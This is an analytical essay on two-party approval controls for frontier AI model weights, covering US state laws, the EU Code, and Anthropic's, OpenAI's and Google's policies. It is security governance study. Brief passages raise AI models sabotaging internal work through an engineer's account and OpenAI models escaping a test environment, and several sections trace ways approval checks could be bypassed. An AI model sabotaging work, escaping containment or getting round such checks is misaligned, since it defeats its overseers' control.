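Two US states have passed laws that mention weights, in nearly the same words. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must cover the cybersecurity practices a company uses to protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

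New York's RAISE Act now follows California's model, after the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text. The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must describe in detail how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

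Because the laws refer to internal parties, the framework must address theft by employees. But the laws leave the method open, so a company could describe a second approver, a sealed network or daily log review. Each framework must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the company decides which ones, so this requirement doesn't make AC-3(2) or RAND's SL3 mandatory.

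New York requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A materially false statement about compliance carries the same penalties, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. So if a developer's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, New York could penalize the developer for letting one person approve a copy alone.

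The state may not learn of a theft, however, because a company must report unauthorized access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. California's definition has the same limit. An earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate went further, covering theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The EU Code is stricter than either version. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, expressly including the copying of weights out of the company.

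### What was in force in December 2026

Some of these texts name two-party control, and the others set only an outcome. None requires it indirectly by pointing to a security level or another standard. The EU Code comes closest, but it calls only for a comparison with RAND's report.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Preliminary and voluntary | Names it for weight operations; the developer lists the acts |
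| NSA guidance | Published advice | Names it as an example, for organizations running others' models |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Published advice | Names it as one option |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Sets an outcome and some other measures |
| EU Code | Voluntary route to complying with a law in force | Sets objectives and other measures; allows substitutes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Sets an outcome |
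| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Sets an outcome |

California's law became final in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. It may ask for more reporting, but it is less clear whether it could demand a particular control, such as a second approver.

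The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The US state laws may not last in their present form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies.

### Whether a rule should name the control

The main argument for naming two-party control in a law is that an inspector can check for it. If a law required two people to approve every copy of the weights, an inspector could ask an engineer to try copying a test file alone, then compare the record of copies with the record of approvals. A duty to secure weights from unauthorized transfer has no such test. A known theft suggests that the developer failed, but a thief may leave no trace, so a year without a known theft doesn't show that the weights were secure.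 The narrow reporting duties in California and New York make such a year even weaker evidence.

Naming a rule doesn't make it checkable, though, as the blank in AC-3(2) shows. The rule would have to specify at least which acts and copies it covers, and whether the requester counts as one of the two parties.

The argument for requiring only an outcome is that methods improve and developers' systems differ. Suppose a law in 2024 had required a second person's approval whenever an engineer read the weights directly. A developer could have complied with an arrangement that falls short of RAND's SL3. An interface that never releases the weights would be safer, but the law would have given the developer no reason to build one. Companies may also do no more than a fixed rule requires.

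Lawmakers and regulators have mostly accepted this second argument. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* concludes that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks. The EU moved in the same direction while drafting its Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) relied on sharper reporting duties instead of key performance indicators, and told companies not to expect indicators in the final version.

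The final Code nevertheless shows how a rule could keep much of both advantages. It pairs each objective with a default measure and lets developers justify a substitute. For two-party control, the objective could be that no single person or account can copy the weights, and the default could be a second person's approval, enforced by software. A developer with sealed hardware could explain why it didn't need the approval step. An inspector would then have a specific control to test or argument to examine. This depends on a regulator with the expertise to reject bad arguments and enough access to test the developer's claims.

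New York's earlier bill left the method to the developer but required a safety protocol specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The amended act dropped that test and instead requires a framework that describes the developer's practices "in detail". It also lets developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

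This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company whose framework requires people in two named roles to approve every copy risks a penalty whenever someone breaks that rule, while a promise of "appropriate access controls" is much harder to violate. The demand for detail counters this incentive, but how strongly will depend on how much detail the new office in the Department of Financial Services requires.

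## Anthropic's rule and the system it describes

No law requires a second approver for model weights, so each developer decides whether to have one and how much to disclose about it. In 2023, Anthropic recommended two-party control for nearly every system around its models, and in 2025 it described a working version for access to weights. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025, but the promise doesn't specifically mention two-party control.

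### From a broad recommendation to general criteria

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called two-party control "necessary to secure advanced AI systems". It wanted the rule applied to all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Under the design it recommended, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Employees must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic thought even young companies without large budgets could do this, and it suggested that governments require it in contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

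That scope is much wider than the weights. It would cover, for example, the machines that prepare training data and the servers that pass users' requests to a model. But Anthropic wrote only that it "is implementing" two-party controls itself, and gave no completion date. *Security controls including securing model weights*, a short statement by Anthropic for the UK government, refers readers to a blog post, apparently the same one, for the company's "views and practices". A reader who followed that reference could easily mistake the recommendation for a description of what Anthropic had already built.

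The first firm promise came in September 2023 with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 covered its models at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive unaided. Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 security measures in place before training such a model, and to pause training if they weren't ready.

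Those measures included insider threat programs, which had to "require multi-party controls". Staff were to reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and company rules were to rely more on code than on people's compliance. The list resembles RAND's SL3 because Anthropic took it from a forthcoming version of RAND's report. It presented multi-party controls as a defense against insiders but didn't specify which acts needed more than one person, so a rule covering a single act might have been enough.

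Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, dropped the list. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it wanted requirements to be "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. The criteria in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, require the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic expected to meet them with measures such as encryption, access management and "weight access minimization and monitoring". It could do so with or without a second approver.

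The details moved to a plan that Anthropic published alongside version 2.0 and labeled non-binding. This plan was its most precise account of two-party control at the time. The plan's entry on access to weights, still shown on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), calls for multi-party authorization and mandatory code review on production code, so that nobody keeps persistent, high-privilege access. Staff would get temporary access with the fewest permissions needed, after a hardware key prompt, a justification and an employee's approval. In a separate entry, Anthropic said it would provide research tools that work without direct access to the weights. It wrote that many of the planned measures were already in place but didn't specify which.

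### One request for access

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 Security Standard for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed this protection but couldn't rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls and explains only a few individually, including two-party control. Anthropic claims in this report that the system exists, which it did not claim in the 2024 plan.

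Suppose an engineer needs to open a model's weight files to find out why a saved copy gives garbled answers. The engineer first authenticates with a physical security key, so someone who has stolen only the password can't continue, and then enters a justification. A second party has to authorize the request when it is made, which rules out standing access. Once approved, the engineer gets access that expires automatically after a limited period.

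Anthropic says this design adds peer review to powerful forms of access, makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, and leaves the security team with less to watch. In a hypothetical company where 50 engineers each need the weights for four hours a week, standing access would mean 50 live permissions at every moment. Access on request would reduce that to an average of about 1.2. Someone reading an unexpected file at 3 a.m. is much easier to notice when nobody should have access at that hour.

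The description fills in some of the six parts of a two-party rule and leaves others blank.

| Part | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| Act covered | "Access to model weights" |
| Who may ask | Any employee who needs access |
| Who may approve | A "second party" |
| When approval comes | At the time of the request |
| How long it lasts | A limited period of unstated length |
| What enforces it | An automated system, without technical details |

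The phrase "second party" means that the requester counts as the first party, so two people are enough. NIST and RAND leave open whether the requester counts as one of the two. The approver is presumably a person and not a program that checks tickets, because Anthropic speaks of peer review, and its earlier texts call for a "coworker" and for "employee approval".

Automatic expiry doesn't prevent theft by itself. Copying a 1 TB model during a four-hour permission would require about 70 megabytes per second, which an ordinary data center connection can easily carry. The time limit therefore depends on another control in the same report, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a cap of 1 GB per hour, for example, an attacker could take only 4 GB in four hours, or 0.4% of the model. Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary and hasn't published the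 rates. It expected them eventually to become low enough that stealing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

### Changes to the code around the weights

The approval system is only as safe as the rules for changing its code. For code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic lists additional reviews on "some changes", mandatory cryptographic signatures on every change, and designated teams that own the most critical parts. Its security staff also review changes to infrastructure, and it checks signatures when it builds software.

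A signature ties a change to the holder of a particular key, which helps an investigator afterward but doesn't stop that person from making the change. Team ownership may do more, because in common code-management tools it means that a member of the owning team has to approve any change to a given file. If Anthropic uses it that way, it has publicly described who must approve code changes more specifically than who must approve access to the weights.

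The word "some" is the main weakness. Anthropic doesn't list the changes that need an additional review, or confirm that they include every change to the approval system and to the list of people who may use it. The additional review may bring in a third person, if a normal review already involves a second, or it may be the only point at which a second person is certain to look.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. For example, Claude re-reviews minor updates to a proposed change that somebody has already approved, so reviewers don't have to reread a long proposal because of a corrected typo. An engineer might be able to exploit this by getting a harmless version approved and then submitting a damaging update as "minor". Whether that would work depends on whether a person must approve the final version, and on who or what decides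 that an update is minor. Anthropic describes Claude as augmenting its reviews, which suggests that people still take part but leaves both points unclear.

### What Anthropic left out

The report's largest omission is that it doesn't specify who may approve a request. A member of the security team, a teammate and someone the requester manages would all count as a second party. Anthropic also doesn't describe what approvers see or how often they refuse. A year without refusals might mean that every request was sound or that approvers weren't reading them.

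The report doesn't distinguish between kinds of access either. Reading part of one file, copying a whole model to a new data center and altering the weights carry very different risks, but all three might go through the same request. It is also unclear whether the rule covers backups, older models and the unfinished copies that developers save during training. The rule applies to "any employee", so it is uncertain how it affects automated jobs and AI agents working with an employee's permissions.

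Anthropic also acknowledges exceptions to its security controls, but doesn't quantify them. Its plans for further work include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and better metrics for whether it closes exceptions on time. These plans cover the whole security program, so they show that some controls had exceptions in May 2025, but not whether two-party control was among them. The published wording could describe two emergency accounts with alarms on them, which would be a minor problem, or an exemption for a whole research team, which would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

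It is reasonable to keep some of this secret. An attacker could use a list of approvers to choose whom to deceive, and a list of open bypasses would be worse. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had kept its plan general to avoid helping attackers. That reason is weaker for summary figures. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many exceptions were open at the end of a quarter, or what share of requests approvers refused.

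In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised that once RAND's report was out, it would publish a more comprehensive list of the ASL-3 security measures it had implemented. Anthropic's 2025 report partly does this, but it explains only a handful of controls, summarizes others in a few words each, and omits the rest.

### How it compares with RAND's SL3

ASL-3 and SL3 are levels on different scales, despite their similar names. Anthropic's policy is to align with RAND's report "where appropriate", which is not a claim to have reached SL3.

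| Subject | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's May 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to sensitive code | At least two people approve, with no way around the rule | Additional reviews on some changes |
| Copying the full weights | Several approvers, including a key executive, and a fixed number of copies | No separate rule described |
| Reading the weights | Only through restricted interfaces | A second party approves "access" of an unstated kind |
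| How long permission lasts | Never persistent; renewed periodically | Expires after a limited period |
| Who reviews sensitive actions | Security staff | A "second party" |
| People with access | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Number not published |
| Data leaving the system | Suggested cap of 1% of the weights per year, or 1 GB per researcher per month | Preliminary limits at unpublished rates |
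| Where weights may be | A small number of centrally managed locations | "Restricted storage locations" |
| Insiders who have access | Among the attackers to stop | Out of scope |

Anthropic's rule is stricter than RAND's about how long permission lasts, because Anthropic requires a new decision for each request instead of a periodic renewal. RAND asks for more on copying than Anthropic describes.

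How Anthropic's rule compares with SL3 on reading the weights depends on what "access" means. If it means that an approved engineer can open the raw files, the rule falls short of SL3. If it means the use of a restricted tool, the rule would be stronger than SL3, because RAND would let one person use such a tool without a second approver. The 2024 plan for research tools without direct access suggests that most daily work was supposed to avoid the raw files, so the approval system might handle only the unusual jobs that those tools can't do.

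### Whom ASL-3 promises to stop

The last row of the table comes from a footnote that Anthropic rewrote in May 2025. Until then, under version 2.1, the company said it would "mitigate most insider risk" and exclude only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That commitment presumably covered an engineer trying to steal the weights for money or out of anger, with no government involved.

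Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, the same month that Anthropic activated the standard. In it, Anthropic defines basic insiders as those with neither persistent nor time-limited access to "systems that process model weights", and sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders, but puts sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised out of scope.

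"Sophisticated" therefore refers to a person's permissions rather than their skill. A new engineer who knows nothing about security is a sophisticated insider if they can ask for access, while a skilled hacker in the finance department is a basic one. The group of sophisticated insiders could be large, because "systems that process model weights" might include every cluster on which researchers train or run models. Anthropic hasn't published the group's size.

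Under this definition, anyone who can request the weights is a sophisticated insider. Two-party control makes these people get a colleague's approval, yet ASL-3's security commitment does not cover stopping them. Basic insiders can't make a request, so other barriers have to keep them out.

The control is still useful under ASL-3. Crime groups and corporate espionage teams are in scope, and they could reach the weights through the account of an engineer who can request access. A hijacker who controls that engineer's laptop still has to persuade a second person. Anthropic gives the same reason, writing that the control makes the compromise of "any one user account less likely to result in exposure". The table below applies the published scope to five invented attacks.

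| Attack | Within ASL-3's scope? | Does the second approval stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| A crime group hijacks the account of an engineer who can request access | Yes | Yes |
| An accountant without access tries to reach the weights | Yes | Not directly, since the accountant can't make a request |
| An engineer who can request access decides to steal the weights | No | Yes, if the approver sees through the stated reason |
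| A rival company bribes that engineer | Unclear | Yes, on the same condition |
| A foreign intelligence service recruits that engineer | No | Yes, on the same condition |

The bribery case is unclear because the attacker is in scope but the person who carries out the theft is not. For states, Anthropic expressly excludes programs that target it through "insider compromise". It makes no such exclusion for companies or criminals, so a strict reader could argue that a bribed engineer still counts as part of an espionage team's attack. The simpler reading is that the footnote excludes every insider with access, whoever pays them.

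The scope also affects what the approver has to check. To stop a hijacker, the approver only needs to confirm that the request came from the engineer, which a short phone call can do. Stopping a dishonest engineer is harder because the approver has to judge whether the work needs the weights at all, and may have to turn down a friend. A company that designed its system to stop hijackers could reasonably settle for the quick check, and would then meet its published standard with limited protection against its own staff.

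### The reasons for the change and the dispute over it

Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". In the changelog, it defends the revision with an argument about each of the two dangers that triggered ASL-3. The first is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects serious harm only if large numbers of users get hold of a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft doesn't significantly affect the risk.

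One objection is that a single thief can supply any number of users by posting the file online. The number of employees with access affects how likely a leak is, but not how far the model spreads afterward. Limiting access to a small group also doesn't guarantee that a leak is unlikely, as Nevo's example of 50 people showed. In its own report from the same month, Anthropic explains that stolen weights would give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", which it calls central to its concerns about misuse.

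The best defense of Anthropic's position is that many strangers can try to jailbreak a public model every day, while it would be very unusual for an employee to steal a model and then publish it or give it to terrorists. This may well be right, but the changelog gives no estimate of either probability. The argument also doesn't fully support Anthropic's conclusion, because even if jailbreaks are the larger danger and deserve more effort, theft by insiders could still be worth covering.

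The second danger is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic argues that the main concern is that the model itself could sabotage work inside the company, which wouldn't require anyone to steal the weights. That is a better reason for leaving thieves out of this part of the standard. Two-party control could still help against sabotage, because an AI system working through one engineer's account would need a second approval to change the weights.

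Anthropic narrowed its standard just before it had to meet it, so critics can argue that it did so because it would otherwise have failed. Anthropic doesn't mention feasibility in the changelog, and its published documents don't show whether it would have failed the older test. In the footnote, Anthropic committed to strengthening the protections in preparation for higher security levels, and when it announced ASL-3, it named "more sophisticated insider threats" as an area for improvement.

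A public dispute about the scope followed. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic has committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Who counts as an insider at those companies' data centers is a separate question. One commenter, apparently writing for Anthropic because they used the phrase "our RSP", replied that the May 2025 update had removed the threat from scope. The post's author disagreed, quoting the footnote's definitions.

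Both sides have some support in the text. The update excludes people with access to the relevant systems, and some staff at a cloud company might fit that description. But Anthropic kept corporate espionage teams on its list of attackers to stop, with no exception for companies that supply its computers. Anthropic could have resolved most of the disagreement by adding a sentence explaining what happens when a listed attacker uses an excluded insider.

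### What Anthropic still promises

The policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 also provided for deleting a model's weights as a last resort. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also calls specific lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels, and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about its risks.

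Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, keeps this structure. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". It names several safeguards against misuse and then refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls". Two-party control is included only through a link to the May 2025 announcement, which lists it. Anthropic says the specifics may change as long as its measures stay at least as robust.

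Anthropic could therefore keep its promise while replacing the approval system with sealed hardware that nobody can read from, which would probably improve its security. It could also drop the second approver and argue that better monitoring makes up for the loss. The policy leaves that judgment largely to Anthropic. The company's risk assessments are approved by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy.

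Disclosure is the main check on such a change. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, the company must keep to the description or report noteworthy departures from it, usually in a later report. So if a Risk Report described two-party control and Anthropic then abandoned it, the public should find out, though perhaps months later. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to describe this control or to count the exceptions to it.

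The revisions since February have made this duty somewhat more useful. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover the safeguards "we are implementing", which could include half-built systems. Under version 3.4, it must cover those "we have implemented as of the coverage date", which can be no more than 30 days before publication, and discuss how well they work. Anthropic must also disclose that each redaction exists and show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Some of them would probably notice if the report falsely described a system they use, and they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously.

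The clearest statement about the present is in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals introduced by version 3.0. In the October 19, 2026 edition, Anthropic says that ASL-3 protections safeguard its most powerful models and that future protections will be at least as rigorous, but that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Version 2.2 required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers, which is now a goal the company hopes and expects to keep meeting.

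The roadmap's security goals go beyond approvals. By July 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements that would harden its systems against compromise of weights and training. By January 1, 2027, it wants central records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". These searches would cover the people ASL-3 leaves out, but because they rely on logs, they might catch a theft only after it happened.

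Anthropic is also experimenting with isolation, which would make protecting the weights less dependent on anyone's approval. In the May 2026 edition of the roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon.

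The current policy covers insiders with the highest levels of access only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with maximal access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions should bind everyone up to the chief executive. A rule that lets an executive approve their own request, or order a subordinate to approve it, would not meet this standard. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will reach this level of research ability as soon as early 2027.

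Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but Version 3.0 does bind it in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead in developing such a model, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument along the recommended lines. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. A rival's stronger approval system might trigger that last commitment if Anthropic had strong evidence of it.

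The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make good arguments and then decides for itself which arguments are good. The blogger also sees almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal view of the new version, anticipates such complaints about the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones.

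That reply is accurate, and it means the older promises were weaker than they looked. But the older versions still gave outsiders a definite requirement to check. Someone who learned in 2024 that Anthropic had trained an ASL-3 model without the required security could have said that it had broken its policy. Someone who learned today that one engineer alone could copy the weights could say so only after showing that Anthropic's protections had become weaker overall, or that a Risk Report had described them wrongly.

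Anthropic says that where the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it handles them in separate compliance documents. Those documents may be firmer than the policy, because a description in them of how Anthropic secures weights is more likely to have legal consequences, for example under New York's amended act.

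## What other developers have promised and what they say they have done

OpenAI reported a multi-party rule for access to its weights in June 2024, eleven months before Anthropic reported that its own was working. OpenAI has since made two more public statements about approvals. The 2024 account is the most detailed, but it is only a blog post. One of the later statements, from 2026, could have legal consequences, but it mentions multi-party approval only as an example. Google has described similar approvals for other systems. Most other leading developers have promised to protect their weights in some way, which is a much more general commitment than requiring a second approver.

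### How a request works at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager, which handles staff permissions on the supercomputers where the company trains its models. A researcher searches the service for the resource they need, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests a role, or bundle of permissions, that would give access to it. The suggestions steer people toward narrow roles so they rely less on broad ones. The request then goes to the approvers named in OpenAI's policy for that resource. For sensitive resources, including storage that holds model weights, access "requires multi-party approval". The permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

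OpenAI also requires multi-party approval to merge code changes into the deployment branch, the version of the code that goes into use. Automated checks enforce the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure changes, usually several times a day, so a setting that someone altered by hand probably wouldn't last long.

This is closer than Anthropic's "additional reviews" on "some changes" to RAND's SL3 rule, which requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code. But OpenAI doesn't say whether AccessManager's own code and policies go through the same branch. If one administrator could edit the policy for weight storage, that person could remove the requirement for a second approval and then request access.

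The weights are stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which creates another possible bypass. AccessManager determines who should have permission, but Azure checks permissions when someone tries to open the files. An administrator who could grant Azure permissions directly might not need AccessManager. OpenAI may well have closed this route, but it doesn't mention the route in its description of the system.

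The account also doesn't specify how many people "multi-party" means, whether the requester is one of them, or what a renewal involves. If two people approve a 30-day permission for an engineer, who can then renew it with one click, the engineer effectively has standing access. The expiry date is a real limit if each renewal needs the same approvals as the first request.

OpenAI's approval, like Anthropic's, covers the permission rather than each use of it, so an engineer could read the files alone at any time until the permission expires. Getting them out of the company would be harder, because OpenAI's research network blocks outgoing traffic except to specific internet destinations.

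OpenAI also writes that it is sometimes "vital to allow exceptions", with other controls to compensate. It doesn't say how many exceptions exist or whether any involve model weights, so the phrase, like Anthropic's "exceptions and bypasses", could describe a minor problem or a serious one.

OpenAI's post states without qualification in one passage that access to weight storage requires multi-party approval. It repeats the rule in a later list of protections for weights, but introduces that list with "These measures may include". Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* then reported that OpenAI "has implemented" the controls. That is a fair reading of the first passage, but the article summarizes OpenAI's post and doesn't independently confirm the claim.

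### The promise in the Preparedness Framework

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks, comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new way of causing such harm that has no ready precedent.

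The framework says "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and two of them concern approvals. Access to models must be strictly limited and protected with strong multi-factor authentication, and such access "may require additional approvals". Changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review".

OpenAI's 2025 promise about access is weaker than its 2024 claim that access to weight storage required approval from more than one party. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could let one engineer open the weights of a High model alone and still keep its promise. An innocent explanation is that the sentence covers "all models", and a small experimental model may not need a second approver. But OpenAI could have written "must" for High models and "may" for the rest.

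The promise about infrastructure is firmer, although "should" is weaker than "must" and OpenAI decides which infrastructure is critical. Both promises also appear in an appendix that OpenAI calls illustrative. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the safeguards there as a definitive list of what it will apply to any given launch, which is hard to reconcile with "We will require".

OpenAI says in the framework that its security practices align with established standards, including NIST's SP 800-53. That doesn't show whether OpenAI requires two-party control, because dual authorization is an optional part of that catalogue. The framework does cover insiders more broadly than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. OpenAI says its practices are designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries", while Anthropic's standard excludes insiders who have or can request access to the weights.

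OpenAI's promise now applies to at least one model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra has presumably also passed the High threshold, so changes to the critical infrastructure around it should need more than one person's approval. Reading its weights might need the same approval, depending on what OpenAI means by "may".

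OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decisions under the framework, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse these decisions.

### The version written for regulators

OpenAI's most recent explicit statement about a second approver is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53 and as the public framework summary that the EU Code of Practice calls for. It doesn't replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

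The entry on unreleased weights says that OpenAI encrypts them, monitors them all the time and restricts access to them through measures such as "multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Because the entry is in the present tense, it is a claim about what OpenAI already does, not a promise. But it doesn't say which acts need approval, who gives it or how long it lasts.

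Even this short phrase matters legally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes SB 53 as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. California can therefore hold the company to a description of security in that framework, unlike one in a blog post about its research infrastructure.

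How much California could hold OpenAI to depends on the "e.g." in OpenAI's 2026 wording. If one engineer opened the weights of an unreleased model in August 2026 without anyone else's approval, that would contradict the flat statement of 2024 unless an exception applied. Under the 2026 wording, OpenAI could reply that multi-party approval is one example of its access controls, and that authentication and logging were working as described. Its defense would be much weaker if it didn't use multi-party approval anywhere, because the example would then be false. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI claims to use multi-party approval somewhere in protecting its unreleased weights.

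Other entries in the same list don't mention a second approver. For people who use the weights through an interface, OpenAI lists authorization, regular access reviews, rate limits and monitoring. Against insider threats, it lists screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic. The interface controls resemble RAND's SL3, which lets one person use a restricted interface alone, but OpenAI doesn't say whether its interface prevents that person from extracting the weights.

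The framework's scope is also narrower than the phrase "unreleased model weights" suggests. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed to outside users and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The entry therefore clearly covers a model that the public can use through ChatGPT but whose weights are unreleased, but it may not cover a research model that never leaves the company.

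OpenAI promises to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material update to the framework. Anyone comparing versions would notice if OpenAI deleted "multi-party approval", but it could require approval for fewer actions without changing the text.

### OpenAI's other statements

OpenAI published several security statements in the summer and fall of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment. One of them, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports stronger isolation for risky work, more security testing and a reduction in "standing privileges", another term for standing access. That reduction supports the purpose of two-party control, but the statement doesn't mention a second approver. It is also consistent with the 2024 account, because permissions for weight storage could already have been temporary while staff or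 software held permanent permissions for other systems.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said the company was "further controlling access to model weights", but did not say how. The phrase could mean more approvers, fewer people with access or tighter limits on software.

These statements mostly concern AI models escaping, not employees taking the weights, so OpenAI had little reason to repeat its approval rule in them. Because they don't mention the rule, they can't show whether it has lapsed or still works as OpenAI described it in 2024. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and it could use the revision to replace "may require additional approvals" with a firmer commitment.

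Two other documents are easy to misread as describing two-party control. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "implementing strict access controls". Such controls could require a second approver, or they could limit access to a few people who can each act alone. In a document on security for OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with governments, OpenAI promises that no individual or entity will gain access to its models "without our direct approval". "Our" refers to the company, and one employee could give approval on its behalf, so the promise restricts outsiders but doesn't specify how many people inside the company must agree.

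### Google's approval systems and its weights

Google has explained in some detail how multi-party authorization works, but for other things. The chapter by Barrett and colleagues is about administering computer systems in general. Google Cloud's statement that its staff need another person's approval concerns customers' data, and the weights of Google's own Gemini models are not a customer's data. (A company that stored its own model on Google Cloud would have a better claim to that protection.)

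These accounts show that Google's engineers understand the control and where it fails. The company very likely has the tools to put Gemini's weights under a similar rule, but it may not have used them that way. To settle this, Google would need to state that its approval system covers the storage that holds Gemini's weights, including backups and research copies.

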